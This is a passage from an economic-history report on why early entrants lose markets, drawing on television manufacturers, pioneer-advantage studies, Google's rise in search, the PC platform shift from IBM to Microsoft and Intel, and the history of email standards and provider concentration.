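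All 134 firms entered within a few years of each other, so differences in timing can't account for much of this gap. The results fit Klepper's theory of shakeouts, in which firms that are better at research tend to outlast the rest. Radio firms innovated more than the others, and large radio firms innovated the most. When Klepper and Simons accounted for innovation, the estimated effect of radio experience became smaller, as we would expect if experience helped firms survive partly by making them better at research.

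The other theories fit less well. The industry agreed on a broadcast standard in 1941, yet the number of manufacturers kept rising until 1951, so the standard alone can't have set off the shakeout. The theory that firms learn how capable they are only by entering a market also has trouble explaining television, because in 1946 someone with a list of the large radio companies could have predicted many of the survivors.

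The study doesn't show that engineering skill alone was responsible. A radio firm still in business in the 1940s had already survived a shakeout and the Great Depression. It probably also had dealers, a known brand and a working relationship with RCA, any of which could have helped it sell televisions. Whether skill or these other advantages mattered more makes little difference for predicting which firms will last, but it is important to a newcomer deciding what to copy.

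### How the winners lost

The companies that overtook the American manufacturers also came from radio. Sony, Matsushita and several other Japanese firms had built transistor radios in the 1950s and knew how to make small, cheap products from solid-state components, meaning transistors and later chips. The American firms' experience was with vacuum tubes, and it lost much of its value when televisions switched to solid-state components around 1970.

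Most of the Japanese firms began with low-cost sets based on American technology, much of it RCA's. They first made portable black-and-white models and sets that retailers such as Sears sold under their own names, then moved on to more expensive ones. By 1979 half the companies making televisions in the United States were subsidiaries of foreign firms, most of them Japanese. Matsushita had bought Motorola's television business in 1974. RCA's television business went to the French company Thomson after General Electric took over RCA.

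Historians disagree about why the American firms responded so badly. Alfred Chandler blamed their managers for straying from electronics. RCA, for example, bought the publisher Random House in 1966 and later went into car rental, frozen food and carpets. Langlois thinks they strayed because competition was weak. The war had crippled foreign rivals, and RCA's licence fees and military contracts let it spend without having to satisfy customers. The two explanations are compatible, since the income from RCA's old inventions helped pay for the acquisitions.

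Governments also influenced the outcome. A 1958 antitrust settlement made RCA put its colour patents into a pool that American manufacturers could use for free if they contributed their own. Foreign firms weren't part of the pool, so RCA could still charge them, which gave it a reason to license its technology to future competitors. The Japanese government protected its home market and subsidised joint research on solid-state televisions. In 1977 the United States negotiated limits on imports from Japan, which encouraged Japanese companies to build more sets in American factories. Zenith accused Japanese manufacturers of conspiring to sell below cost in America, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1986.

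It is hard to say how much Japan's policy contributed. A protected home market gave Japanese manufacturers time to grow, but American manufacturers also had two decades with little foreign competition and did not use them well. Subsidies also work better when firms already have relevant skills, as the Japanese firms did.

### Do pioneers usually win?

Du Mont's failure could have been bad luck, so it helps to look at pioneers in many industries. A pioneer is the first firm to sell a product in a new category. Research in the 1980s generally found that pioneers did very well. In PIMS, a large database of businesses, pioneers had an average market share of about 29% and made up 70% of market leaders.

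Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, doubted these findings because of how PIMS collected its data. PIMS covered only surviving businesses, so it left out pioneers that had failed. It also let companies classify themselves, and 52% said they were pioneers, including direct competitors. Memories of who came first are unreliable. In the 1960s the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as the "pioneer in restaurant franchising" and the most fabulous success among restaurant chains, but a reader today would probably think that description referred to McDonald's.

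To avoid relying on memory, Golder and Tellis used 450 articles and 125 books written at the time to reconstruct the history of 50 product categories. They analysed 36 of these in detail. Seventeen were fairly recent consumer products, such as microwave ovens and light beer, 12 came from a list of brands that had stayed at or near the top since 1923, and seven had a famous pioneer. Including the last two groups should have biased the results in favour of pioneers. A pioneer counted as a failure if its brand was no longer on sale in the category.

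| Measure | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders in the table are the firms with the largest market share when sales began to grow rapidly. On average, they entered 13 years after the pioneer, but five years after it in categories that began after the Second World War. In those categories, the typical pioneer led the market for only five years. Among pioneers of durable goods, such as appliances, 67% failed, compared with 28% of pioneers of food, soap and other goods that people buy repeatedly.

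Leaving out the pioneers that failed almost doubles the group's average market share, to 19%. Golder and Tellis suspected that much of the remaining gap between their results and those from PIMS came from early leaders calling themselves pioneers, since early leaders had an average share of 28%, close to what PIMS reported for pioneers.

The comparison with early leaders is unfair to pioneers, though. Early leaders have by definition already beaten their competitors, so their low failure rate is weak evidence of how a firm that decides to wait would do. That firm would become one of many later entrants, and most of those fail too, as nearly all the American television makers did. The pioneers' 47% failure rate looks rather good by comparison, although it counts brands and not producers. The study gives good reason to doubt that pioneers keep their lead, but it doesn't show that they would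 have done better by entering later.

The results also depend on how broadly one defines a category. Golder and Tellis treated 3M as the pioneer of copying machines because its Thermofax went on sale in 1950, nine years before Xerox's copier. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying, which they consider a separate market. Accepting their view would raise the number of pioneers still leading only from four to five out of 36, or 14%, but similar disputes could arise over other categories. The argument for broad categories is that if categories are narrow enough, every leader is the pioneer of something, and nobody could disprove the theory that pioneers end up leading.

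Colour television is one of the four categories in which the pioneer still led. RCA was first to sell the sets, and its brand had the largest market share when the study appeared. Thomson owned the brand by then, so a brand can evidently keep its lead after its original owner has lost the business.

Later research has not settled the question. William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that pioneers made higher profits than followers for about 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. In 1997 Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon compared earlier tests of whether pioneers had an advantage. Tests that measured market share were much more likely to find one than tests that measured profit or survival. They found little evidence that leaving out failed firms had affected the results, which weakens part of the case against the older studies.

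UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* reports that Lieberman now thinks "on balance, first-movers don't do well". His review with Montgomery was more cautious, describing the evidence on survival as very mixed. One of the surveys it covers found no relationship between firms' order of entry and how long they lasted.

The type of product explains some of the disagreement. Lieberman and Montgomery argue that a pioneer needs something to protect its lead, such as technology that others can't copy, control of a scarce resource, customers who would find it hard to switch, or a network effect. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* studied 36 product categories and found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. Pioneers also did worse where buyers cared most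 about quality and better where buyers wanted variety. Television seems closer to a market where quality matters most, since most buyers agreed on what made a good picture.

Even network effects don't reliably protect a pioneer. *First in, First out?* (2004), a study of 45 office products and consumer durables, found that network effects generally shortened pioneers' survival. A pioneer may run out of money while buyers wait to see which version will become the standard. The study also found that network effects lengthened pioneers' survival when products were more radical and technologically intense, and that they helped large pioneers more than small ones.

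Pioneers also have less time alone in the market than they once did. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average time before a competitor arrived fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

### How Google won search from behind

In web search, a late entrant won. WebCrawler and Lycos appeared in 1994 and AltaVista in 1995, but Google did not become a company until 1998. The earlier engines ranked pages mainly by the words they contained, which worked less well as the web grew and site owners filled their pages with popular search terms.

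Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were graduate students at Stanford who had been studying the links between web pages. Their method, PageRank, treats a link as a vote for the page it leads to, and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves. A page divides its score among the pages it links to, so one with a score of six and three links passes two points to each. The computer repeats the calculation until the scores settle, with an adjustment that stops groups of pages from simply passing points among themselves. Site owners could easily add words to their own pages, but they found it harder to get links from respected sites.

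The earlier search engines had little protection from a better product. People could switch by typing a different address, and a search engine did not become more useful to someone because their friends used it. Google was late to the business model as well. GoTo.com began auctioning advertisements next to search results in 1998, and Google introduced its own version in 2002. Google's auction also considered how often people clicked on an advertisement, so a high bid alone did not guarantee the top position.

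Google later came from behind in browsers too. It released Chrome in 2008, well over a decade after Netscape's browser, and Chrome became the most popular browser in the world. But Axios notes that winning mattered less by then, because smartphone apps had taken over some of what browsers did.

Google's success doesn't fit the television pattern neatly. Its founders had not come from an established company in a related industry, whereas AltaVista belonged to Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker. Google's advantage was a research result that made its search engine noticeably better. Established firms often have such an advantage, as the radio makers did, but a new firm can too.

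### Being first and being prepared

The best test of whether preparation matters more than being first comes from computer disk drives. *Swift and Smart* (Franco, Sarkar and colleagues, 2009) followed the whole industry from 1977 to 1997. Each new, smaller drive size opened a new market, so firms had several chances to be early. The study counted a firm as a pioneer if it sold a drive of the new size within a year of that size's introduction. It measured a firm's technical strength by how densely its best drives stored data, compared with the best drives of the same size on the market.

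On average, pioneering made no clear difference to a firm's survival, but established firms that entered a new market later survived better than those that stayed out. The result changed once the researchers took technical strength into account. Their estimates imply that pioneering began to help a firm when its drives stored about 33% as much data per square inch as the best available, and became better than following at about 45%. The average firm stood at 38%, so a typical firm did better to follow. These thresholds are rough because the data included only 21 cases of pioneering.

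Being first therefore seems to add to a strength that a firm already has. A strong firm can use the extra time to improve its product and find customers before competitors arrive, while a weak firm spends money showing that a market exists and then loses it to a better competitor. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) gives the example of Gillette, which kept improving its safety razor and overtook the pioneer, Star.

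A firm can also enter a market after the pioneer but before most of the customers. Google entered search four years after WebCrawler, when most of the people who now use the web had not yet gone online. RCA and Zenith began selling televisions after Du Mont, but before 1950, when nine in ten American homes still had no set. All three firms had time to grow before the market filled up. For frontier AI, the order in which firms launched their first chatbots is therefore a weaker guide to which will succeed than what they could already do at the time and how much of the market was still open.

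## How did control of the personal computer pass from IBM to Microsoft and Intel?

IBM entered the PC market six years after the first machine went on sale, when few offices had one. Its design soon became the standard. Ten years later most new PCs still followed that design, but IBM no longer controlled it. Microsoft supplied the operating system, the software that runs the machine and that other programs depend on. Intel supplied most of the microprocessors, the chips that do the calculating. IBM was one of many companies that assembled the parts.

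### From hobbyists to offices

The Altair 8800 of 1975 was little more than an Intel microprocessor in a box. It had 256 bytes of memory, and its owner entered instructions with switches and read the results from lights. But MITS, the small company that made it, had included slots for extra memory and other equipment. *Networks and innovation in a modular system* (Langlois and Robertson, 1992) describes how small businesses, many of them in garages, sprang up to make products for the slots. When MITS tried to make customers buy its poor memory boards to get software they wanted, they copied the software instead. Within months another company, IMSAI, was selling a clone, a computer that worked with the same software and add-ons.

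In 1977 Apple, Commodore and Radio Shack each launched a computer with its own operating system, and all three quickly outsold the Altair and its clones. Lee Felsenstein, who led a hobbyists' club in California, had predicted that the Altair's design would drive out the others because so much software already existed for it. But the three companies sold to people who weren't hobbyists and so had no Altair software to lose.

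The spreadsheet then changed who bought PCs. A student invented VisiCalc and began selling it with partners in 1979. When an accountant changed one figure in a table, the program updated every total that depended on it. Many office workers bought an Apple II to run it. WordStar, a word processor, similarly increased sales of computers that used CP/M, an operating system that worked on many brands. *Creative Destruction in the PC Industry* (Bresnahan, 2004) points out that neither Apple nor the sellers of CP/M invented these programs, and that Apple had designed much of the Apple II with games in mind. Apple's revenue rose from $8 million in 1978 to $335 million in 1981, according to Langlois's *Computers and Semiconductors*. Apple's new customers worked for companies that already bought large computers from IBM.

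### IBM's entry and the clones

IBM normally made its own computers, but to enter the market quickly, it assembled the PC from parts that anyone could buy, including an Intel microprocessor, and hired Microsoft to provide the operating system. It also let Microsoft license that system, MS-DOS, to other computer makers. Software companies could easily adapt their CP/M programs to the PC, so it soon had plenty of software.

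Apple and the sellers of CP/M anticipated the office market, but Apple's business computer, the Apple III, kept breaking down, and the redesign of CP/M took too long. IBM's name helped with corporate customers, but it can't have been enough by itself, because Texas Instruments, Xerox and other famous companies failed with PCs in the same years.

Other manufacturers could buy the same parts as IBM and license MS-DOS from Microsoft. The main obstacle to copying the PC was the BIOS, a small piece of software that connects the operating system to the hardware. IBM had put some of it on a chip and copyrighted it, and sued three companies for infringement. But the copyright covered IBM's code, not its function, so firms such as Phoenix wrote new code that did the same job and sold it to clone makers. By one 1986 estimate, final assembly took two hours and added only $10 to the cost of a PC.

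Langlois (1992), in *External Economies and Economic Progress*, collected market shares from surveys and the trade press.

| Date | What the figures cover | Share |
|---|---|---|
| January 1977 | 181 computers owned by members of Felsenstein's club | IMSAI 24%, Altair 18% |
| 1985 | MS-DOS computers shipped worldwide by US-based makers | IBM 65% |
| 1986 | MS-DOS computers shipped worldwide by US-based makers | IBM 48% |
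| 1988 | PCs sold in the United States | Apple 12.9%, IBM 12.5% |

The 1988 figure covers a different market, so IBM's share did not really fall by three-quarters in two years. The 1985 and 1986 figures are comparable, and they show a drop of 17 points. That drop did not hurt Microsoft, because every computer counted ran MS-DOS, whoever made it.

IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with a new line of computers, the PS/2. Its proprietary connection for add-on cards, the Micro Channel, did not accept customers' existing cards. In 1988 nine competitors, including Compaq and Hewlett-Packard, backed a rival design that did. IBM also introduced new standards for networking and a new operating system, but customers already had an industry standard that worked, and they could buy computers built to it from many companies.

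In 1990 Microsoft released Windows 3.0, which let people work with pictures and a pointer instead of the typed commands that MS-DOS required. Apple's Macintosh had offered this since 1984, and IBM, the sellers of VisiCalc and Microsoft itself had all tried to bring it to the PC, with little success. By 1990 PC hardware was powerful and cheap enough to run such software well, and Windows also ran the programs that people already owned. Bresnahan's list of the leading products in each part of the industry shows how the positions changed.

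| Product | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Apple and many others | IBM, later joined by clones | Many makers |
| Operating system | CP/M | MS-DOS and IBM's version of it | Windows |
| Microprocessor | Intel and Zilog | Intel and AMD | Intel and AMD |
| Spreadsheet | VisiCalc | Lotus 1-2-3 | Microsoft Excel |
| Word processor | WordStar | WordPerfect | Microsoft Word |

### Why the platform outlasted IBM's control

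Bresnahan worked out much of his explanation with another economist, Shane Greenstein. They start from the fact that computer buyers also spend money on programs, staff training and building up files. Much of that spending is wasted if the buyers switch to an incompatible platform.

Suppose an office has spent $2,000 per PC on programs and training that work only with IBM-compatible machines. When an IBM PC wears out, replacing it with an incompatible computer that costs $500 less than a new IBM would leave the office $1,500 worse off, because it would have to spend the $2,000 again. A compatible clone from Compaq at the same lower price would save it $500. The office's past spending therefore gives it a reason to stay with IBM-compatible machines, but not to buy them from IBM.

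IBM had both kinds of protection with its System/360, the family of large computers it launched in the 1960s. The System/360 was also a platform, with programs that ran across the whole family, but IBM kept most of its design proprietary. Customers who wanted to keep using their 360 programs usually had to keep buying from IBM.

Software companies also help a platform to last, because they write more programs for a platform with many owners, and those programs attract more buyers. Economists call this an indirect network effect, since a PC owner gains from a stranger's purchase only through the extra programs it encourages. Suppose a program costs $1 million to write, brings in $50 a copy and sells to one in 50 owners of a computer that can run it. On a platform with a million owners, it sells 20,000 copies and recovers its cost. On a platform with 100,000 owners, it brings in only $100,000,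 so it wouldn't be worth writing for that platform alone.

The effect is weaker if a finished program is cheap to convert. If conversion cost $60,000, the smaller platform in this example would get the program too. Langlois and Robertson report that by 1980 Microsoft was writing software in a neutral form on a larger computer and using a translator program to adapt it to each type of PC. They conclude that network effects were only part of the reason for the IBM PC's success.

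A sudden rise in the number of buyers can also weaken a leader's network effects. Someone joining an office full of VisiCalc users had good reason to choose VisiCalc. But the IBM PC brought in many companies that had never used a spreadsheet, and their employees mainly needed to exchange files with one another. These companies chose Lotus 1-2-3, which was a better product. Windows 3.0 later brought in another large group of new users, and Excel overtook 1-2-3. Both programs lost their lead after another company improved the computer or the operating system, a change their owners could not prevent.

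### How suppliers and outsiders got ahead of the leader

Bresnahan and Greenstein use the term "divided technical leadership" for an industry in which different firms control different parts of a platform and any of them can move it forward. Customers soon found IBM's standard for connecting monitors to the PC inadequate. A start-up called Hercules sold a better graphics card that ignored the standard, and Lotus made versions of its 1-2-3 spreadsheet that needed a card at least as good. When programs outgrew the PC's memory, Lotus, Intel and Microsoft set the standard for adding more. Compaq released a PC with Intel's new 80386 microprocessor before IBM did.

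Lotus, Intel and Microsoft had good reason to help IBM's competitors. Cheaper and faster PCs meant more customers for Lotus, more chip sales for Intel and more licences for Microsoft, whichever company made the PCs. Intel and Microsoft had helped IBM enter the market in 1981, but they remained free to supply other companies.

People still disagree about whether IBM made a mistake. Bresnahan describes its choice as risky, with large immediate benefits and uncertain later costs, and thinks we can learn little from the debate. A slower, closed project might have failed. But IBM could also have bought the parts from other companies and still insisted on exclusive rights to the operating system. We can't tell how that would have turned out from the failures of companies that built everything themselves.

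Bresnahan and Greenstein argue that a new platform can replace an established one through "indirect entry", even if buyers' spending protects the established platform. Newcomers grow in a part of the market that the leader ignores, then move into the leader's own market. Before that move, they can earn money from people the leader isn't serving while they build up the full range of software and the trust of the leader's customers that a direct challenger would need from the start.

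The PC entered the wider computer industry this way. Hobbyists bought early microprocessors even though they were too weak to compete with mainframes, the large central machines that companies and governments used, or with minicomputers, the smaller ones common in laboratories. Langlois and Robertson note that by the early 1980s, a $3,500 PC could replace a $10,000 word-processing machine and also keep accounts like a $100,000 minicomputer.

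Word and Excel followed a similar route. Microsoft had tried and failed for about ten years to break into the largest markets for office software. Meanwhile, both programs came to lead the much smaller Macintosh market, where Microsoft learned to write software for a graphical interface. When Windows brought such an interface to the PC, Microsoft had tested products ready. Its competitors complained that Microsoft had misled them about its plans for Windows, so its Macintosh experience may not fully explain the programs' success on the PC.

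IBM's entry into the personal computer market in 1981 also fits the pattern, although IBM was not new to computing. It had built its reputation with corporate customers by selling mainframes, and it used that reputation in a market that Apple and others had opened.

### Did it pay to rely on outside suppliers?

Langlois argues that the most successful PCs made the most use of other companies' products, and that the worst failures came from firms that tried to do without them. He and Robertson attribute this to modularity, which means that different firms can design a product's parts separately as long as the parts fit together. A modem maker, for example, can sell a faster modem without anyone redesigning the computer. Many firms can therefore try different ideas at once, which is especially useful when nobody yet knows what customers will do with the product. Assembling a PC from parts was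 also cheap, so buyers could choose the combination they wanted.

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), the largest maker of minicomputers, is Langlois and Robertson's main example of failure. It designed and built every part of its Professional computer except the hard disk and the power cord. The machine won design awards, but few people bought it, and DEC lost about $900 million on its desktop computers. The Professional also had its own operating system, with little software available for it, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from making the parts in-house and how much from the lack of software. Texas Instruments failed with a business PC that wasn't fully IBM-compatible, which suggests that incompatibility alone could make a PC fail.

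Langlois and Robertson found a similar pattern in the record industry. Columbia launched the long-playing record in 1948 and offered to license the process to its competitors. RCA had given competitors its television blueprints a year earlier, but in records it introduced a rival format, the 45-rpm single with a large centre hole, and its players could not take Columbia's discs. RCA lost $4.5 million on records before it began to issue long-playing records in January 1950, while Columbia made $3 million. Even so, RCA's single became the standard for short recordings.

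Apple is the hardest case for Langlois's argument. The Macintosh could not run IBM PC programs or even Apple II programs, and Apple did not let other companies make compatible machines. According to the theory, the Macintosh should have failed, as DEC's Professional had. Yet in 1988 Apple sold slightly more computers than IBM in the United States. Langlois and Robertson call Apple's place in the market a niche, though a "quite roomy" one. It is difficult to say what evidence would count against their argument if a niche can be larger than IBM's share of the American market.

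Apple used outside suppliers but kept the overall design and the operating system for itself. In 1982 it bought disk drives from Shugart, Alps and Seagate, monitors from Sanyo and memory chips from several companies, and made little more than the case, the power supply and the disk controllers itself. The Macintosh's most popular office programs came from Microsoft.

Apple's survival therefore weakens the argument for letting competitors copy the whole machine, but not the argument for buying parts and encouraging other people's software. Allowing copies made IBM's design the standard, but IBM sold its PC business in 2005, while Apple still makes the Macintosh. Langlois and Robertson also expected the advantages of modularity to shrink as a product matured. Once stereo makers knew what most listeners wanted, people increasingly bought complete systems from companies such as Sony instead of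 choosing each component.

### Why new PC makers took so long to gain ground

New firms entered the PC industry fastest in the 1980s, but for most of the decade they took little of the market from the leaders. In *Indices That Capture Creative Destruction*, Mazzucato and Tancioni (2005) measured shifts in market share by adding up the change in each leading firm's share, whether it rose or fell. If IBM lost five percentage points in a year and Compaq gained five, the index would be ten. The index was 1.4 for the 1970s, 11.5 for the 1980s and 17.9 for the 1990s.

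The 1970s figure means little, because the industry began in 1975 and some of the ten firms in the index did not yet exist. The rise from the 1980s to the 1990s is more informative. While IBM controlled the design, newcomers had to follow it, so they could offer lower prices but not a very different computer. Mazzucato and Tancioni argue that Intel's newer chips, Windows and the web ended IBM's control over innovation, which let firms that had entered years earlier gain on IBM. Buyers began to care more about the chip and software inside a PC than about who made it.

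The change probably began before 1990. IBM's large loss of market share in 1986 came before Windows 3.0 and the web, and even Mazzucato and Tancioni sometimes date the instability from the late 1980s. Open University's *Changes in industry structure* also places the disruption in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It says a few companies were gaining larger shares again by 2001, when Dell was cutting prices to increase its own.

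These findings and Bresnahan's claim that new firms stopped displacing the leaders in the mid-1990s can both be right, because he is mainly describing operating systems, microprocessors and office software, while Mazzucato and Tancioni measured companies that sold computers. In the 1990s the PC makers fought hard over market share, and nearly all of them bought from Microsoft and Intel.

### When profit moves to a component supplier

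An assembler is in a weak position when many other companies can do its job equally well. Clone makers needed little equipment or expertise to build PCs, so competition pushed down prices. Customers then bought more PCs, each of which needed an operating system and a microprocessor.

The supplier also has to be free to sell to the assembler's competitors. IBM had agreed in 1981 that Microsoft could do this. Apple owned the Macintosh's operating system and did not license it to rivals in the 1980s, so no outside supplier could take Apple's profit.

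A supplier gains little from this freedom if its customers can easily replace its product. Every PC needed memory chips and a microprocessor, and Intel was an early leader in both. But memory chips were standardised, so computer makers could easily switch suppliers. Langlois reports that American companies' peak market share for each type of memory chip fell from 95% for the earliest to 2% for the one that was new in 1990, as Japanese manufacturers took over. Intel left the memory business but kept its lead in microprocessors, which had to run the programs that PC owners already had. AMD learned to make microprocessors that could run those programs too, and this serious competition left Intel less secure than Microsoft.

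Legal protection doesn't necessarily make a component hard to replace. IBM held the copyright on its BIOS, and every IBM-compatible PC needed an equivalent, but the BIOS had a limited set of functions that a small company could reproduce. Reproducing Windows would have meant supporting thousands of programs written for it, and Microsoft tightly controlled the technical information a rival would have needed.

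Even then, the supplier keeps its profit only while the component remains necessary. In the mid-1990s, Netscape's browser and Java, a programming system from the computer maker Sun, could have made Windows much easier to replace by letting people use programs that worked on any operating system. Bresnahan argues that Microsoft prevented this by stopping PC makers and internet providers from distributing the new products widely. He isn't neutral, since he worked in the US government's antitrust division during its case against Microsoft, but he says nobody can know whether Windows would otherwise have lost its position.

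## Why did email adopt an open standard and still become concentrated?

Microsoft kept its hold on the PC because it owned a standard that other companies' programs needed. Nobody owns the email standard, so anyone can set up a mail server and exchange messages with other servers without buying a licence. Yet in 2026 Google and Microsoft received the mail for more than a third of popular domains (the part of an email address after the @).

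### Paying by the message

Researchers already used email routinely when companies began selling it to the public. The online service CompuServe offered it to owners of personal computers from September 1979, according to *Email Innovation Timeline* (Feinler and Vittal, 2022). The telephone company GTE, the telegraph company Western Union and the long-distance carrier MCI followed, mainly aiming at business customers. The US Postal Service sold E-COM, which turned electronic messages into paper letters. *Selling E-Mail to America* (Schwantes, 2014) gives these services' early prices.

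| Service | Opened | Standing charge | Charge for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telenet (GTE) | 1980 | $100 a month, plus a fee for the mailbox | By the minute; nothing per message |
| E-COM (Postal Service) | 1982 | $50 a year | 26 cents for a one-page letter |
| EasyLink (Western Union) | 1982 | None for customers who spent $25 by their fourth month | $1.35 a message |
| MCI Mail | 1983 | $18 a year | $1 for up to 7,500 characters; $2 for up to three printed pages |

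When MCI Mail opened, a stamp cost 20 cents and a coast-to-coast phone call cost just under 50 cents a minute, so some businesses would pay a dollar for a message that arrived at once. After a year the service had about 100,000 subscribers, but only about 12,000 used it regularly. MCI had enrolled most of the others automatically because they used a partner's database service. Subscribers also had to check their inboxes to know they had mail. One technology writer complained in 1984 that a letter had sat in his MCI inbox for three weeks before he found it. MCI began offering to telephone customers when they had mail.

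Far more people had email at work, on a system their employer ran, than through a public service. According to a *Business Week* report summarised in Jensen's *commercial e-mail* (1989), corporate systems from IBM and Digital had 3 million mailboxes, while five leading public services had about 700,000 combined. These office systems were often closed to outsiders. Nearly 400,000 IBM employees could use the company's internal network, but only certain employees could exchange mail with people outside the company, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *E-Mail Zaps Without a ZIP*.

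The public services also could not exchange messages with each other, because each had its own technical rules. A customer of MCI could not write to a customer of General Electric's network (Los Angeles Times, 1989). No two American public services were linked until February 1986, when MCI Mail connected with CompuServe.

### How regulators reshaped E-COM

In 1978 the Postal Service proposed E-COM, a service for companies that sent bills and notices in bulk. A company would send its text to the Postal Service's computer, which would pass it to one of 25 post offices near the recipients. Staff there would print the letters and put them in the ordinary mail.

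*The Premature Death of Electronic Mail* (Ellis, 2013) describes the opposition to the Postal Service's new electronic mail service. AT&T, MCI and other companies feared that the Postal Service would use income from its monopoly on letters to undercut them, and might later claim a monopoly on messages between computers. The Postal Service said it had no such intention. Electricity and gas companies, which mailed hundreds of millions of bills a year, didn't want their postage to pay for the new service.

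Graphnet, which sold a service similar to E-COM, complained to the FCC. In 1979 the FCC announced it would regulate all of E-COM, including delivery of the printed letters. The Postal Rate Commission, whose approval E-COM needed, wanted to avoid a fight over jurisdiction, so it approved a different design. Customers now had to hire a private carrier to get their messages to each post office, and E-COM had to cover its own costs. It still carried 15.3 million letters in the 1983 fiscal year. The commission then recommended doubling the price of a one-page letter to 52 cents, and the Postal Service closed E-COM in September 1985.

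Ellis blames politics for E-COM's failure. The redesign did remove its main convenience, but the original version might not have lasted either. MCI Mail also printed and posted letters, and eventually stopped because of the cost. To compete with email, the Postal Service would have had to deliver messages to a screen, which it had not proposed to do.

### Why a large network has less reason to connect

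Email has a direct network effect because each new user is someone else to write to. A new PC owner helped other owners only by encouraging companies to develop more programs.

Suppose one email service has 900,000 users, another has 100,000, and neither can reach the other. If they connect, everyone can reach a million people, which is ten times as many as before for users of the small service but only about 11% more for users of the large one. The small service might therefore pay a good deal to connect, while the large one may not think it worth the trouble.

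Linking would also take an advantage away from the large service. While the services are separate, newcomers tend to choose the large one because more people are there, even if it is more expensive or works less well. Once the services are linked, both reach the same million people, so the large one has to compete on price and quality. It may therefore refuse a link that its own customers would like.

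No public service was that dominant in the 1980s. In a 1988 survey cited by Schwantes, EasyLink ranked first with 175,000 active accounts and MCI Mail fourth with 100,000. Connecting the two would have helped both, letting EasyLink's customers reach 57% more accounts and MCI Mail's customers 175% more.

Even so, the services moved slowly until large customers pushed them. Aerospace companies used email to coordinate contracts and research with one another. In 1988 their trade association warned the email companies to connect their networks by March 1989 or lose its members' business. By May, the five services in Jensen's summary had agreed on a common standard for exchanging mail. A dominant service might have been harder to threaten, because its customers would have had no comparable service to switch to.

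### X.400 against SMTP

The standard they chose was X.400. An international committee of telephone administrations, the CCITT, had published it in 1984, after several years of work on joining incompatible email systems. The oil company BP still had eleven such systems in 1992. Linking every pair of eleven systems directly takes 55 connections, but linking each of them to a shared backbone takes only eleven. Almost all Western governments and most large computer makers supported X.400, according to Jakobs, in *Why Then Did the X.400 E-mail Standard Fail?*

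SMTP, the internet's email standard, had come from American research networks two years earlier. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works today. The sender's server looks up the recipient's domain in a public directory, which lists the server that accepts mail for that domain, and sends the message there. The domain's owner chooses that server and can change the listing.

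Jakobs thinks X.400 failed largely because of its own flaws. The CCITT published standards only every four years, so it issued the first version of X.400 before it was ready rather than wait until 1988. That version relied on other unfinished standards. It was 327 pages long and had so many options that two products could comply with it and still be unable to exchange mail. Its designers had assumed that people used terminals connected to a central computer that was always on, so they provided nowhere to keep messages while a PC was switched off.

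The committee also changed the goal of X.400 from connecting existing email systems to providing a complete system for every desk. By the mid-1980s, most offices already had their own email systems and needed only a way to connect them. Jakobs also blames the telephone monopolies, which held all the votes. They designed X.400 so that international messages would pass through their networks, where they could charge for them.

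He rejects the popular view that X.400 failed because of the internet, since the internet had only about 2,000 computers in 1986. That figure is good evidence about the early years but not about later ones. The American services did not agree to link through X.400 until 1989, the same year that MCI Mail and CompuServe also connected to the internet. By then X.400 had a cheaper rival. Internet mail software came free with Unix, an increasingly popular operating system, while an office with an older email system needed a gateway, a product that translates between systems, to reach an X.400 network, according to Library Systems Newsletter (1989).

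Calling X.400 a failure would also be an overstatement. It connected commercial networks, as first intended, and airlines were still using it for operational messages when Jakobs wrote, nearly 30 years after it appeared. It did not win the larger role that the committee added. SMTP lacked some useful features of X.400, such as standard, widely used confirmation that a message had arrived.

Offices that chose the losing email standard could still write to people who used the winning one, because in 1986 Steve Kille of University College London published rules for translating messages between the two. Buyers of RCA's and Columbia's incompatible record players had no comparable way to play the other company's records.

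These connections made it hard to charge by the message. MCI's customers now exchanged mail with internet users who paid nothing to send it, and a message looked much the same whichever service carried it. Free web-based email arrived in 1996. MCI Mail closed in 2003, after its parent company, WorldCom, went bankrupt.

### Why mail moved to a few providers

Hotmail and RocketMail, two early free email services, let people read their mail in any web browser. Google's Gmail followed in 2004 with a gigabyte of free storage, hundreds of times what Hotmail then gave its free users. Gmail was late, but because email used an open standard, its first users could write to everyone who already had email, not only to each other as on a closed network.

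The same openness let in spam. When MCI connected to the internet in 1989, its engineers didn't think of that possibility. In Route Fifty's *Remembering MCI Mail* (2007), Vinton Cerf, who helped design MCI Mail, recalled "a high degree of trust" among the people who developed the technology. Because SMTP accepts messages from strangers, the receiving server has to filter them.

Filtering favours large providers. A company that handles mail for millions of people can spot the same unwanted message arriving in thousands of mailboxes and block it in all of them, while a firm with 50 employees has far fewer messages to compare. A large provider can also spread the cost of improving its filter over more mailboxes, the same advantage that Klepper thought large manufacturers had in research.

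Filters can also make it harder for small senders to reach inboxes. SMTP lets a new server connect to Google's, but Google decides whether the message reaches an inbox. Berezin (2026) says in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* that anyone who has recently set up a new mail server knows how hard it is to get its messages accepted at scale.

The largest providers can therefore add their own rules to the standard. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to publish a DMARC record, a public instruction about what to do with messages that fail an identity check. The two companies had enough power to make senders comply, and many more domains then published a record. But Berezin found that only 46.9% of the 458,467 domains with a record fully enforced it, and most of the others had records instructing receivers to take no action.

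Many organisations, meanwhile, stopped running their own mail servers. Berezin estimates that the share of popular domains with email that ran their own fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. Many moved to Google Workspace or Microsoft 365, which bundle email with calendars and office software. SMTP made the move easy, because a company could keep its addresses and change its directory listing without the people who wrote to it noticing.

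### How concentrated is email?

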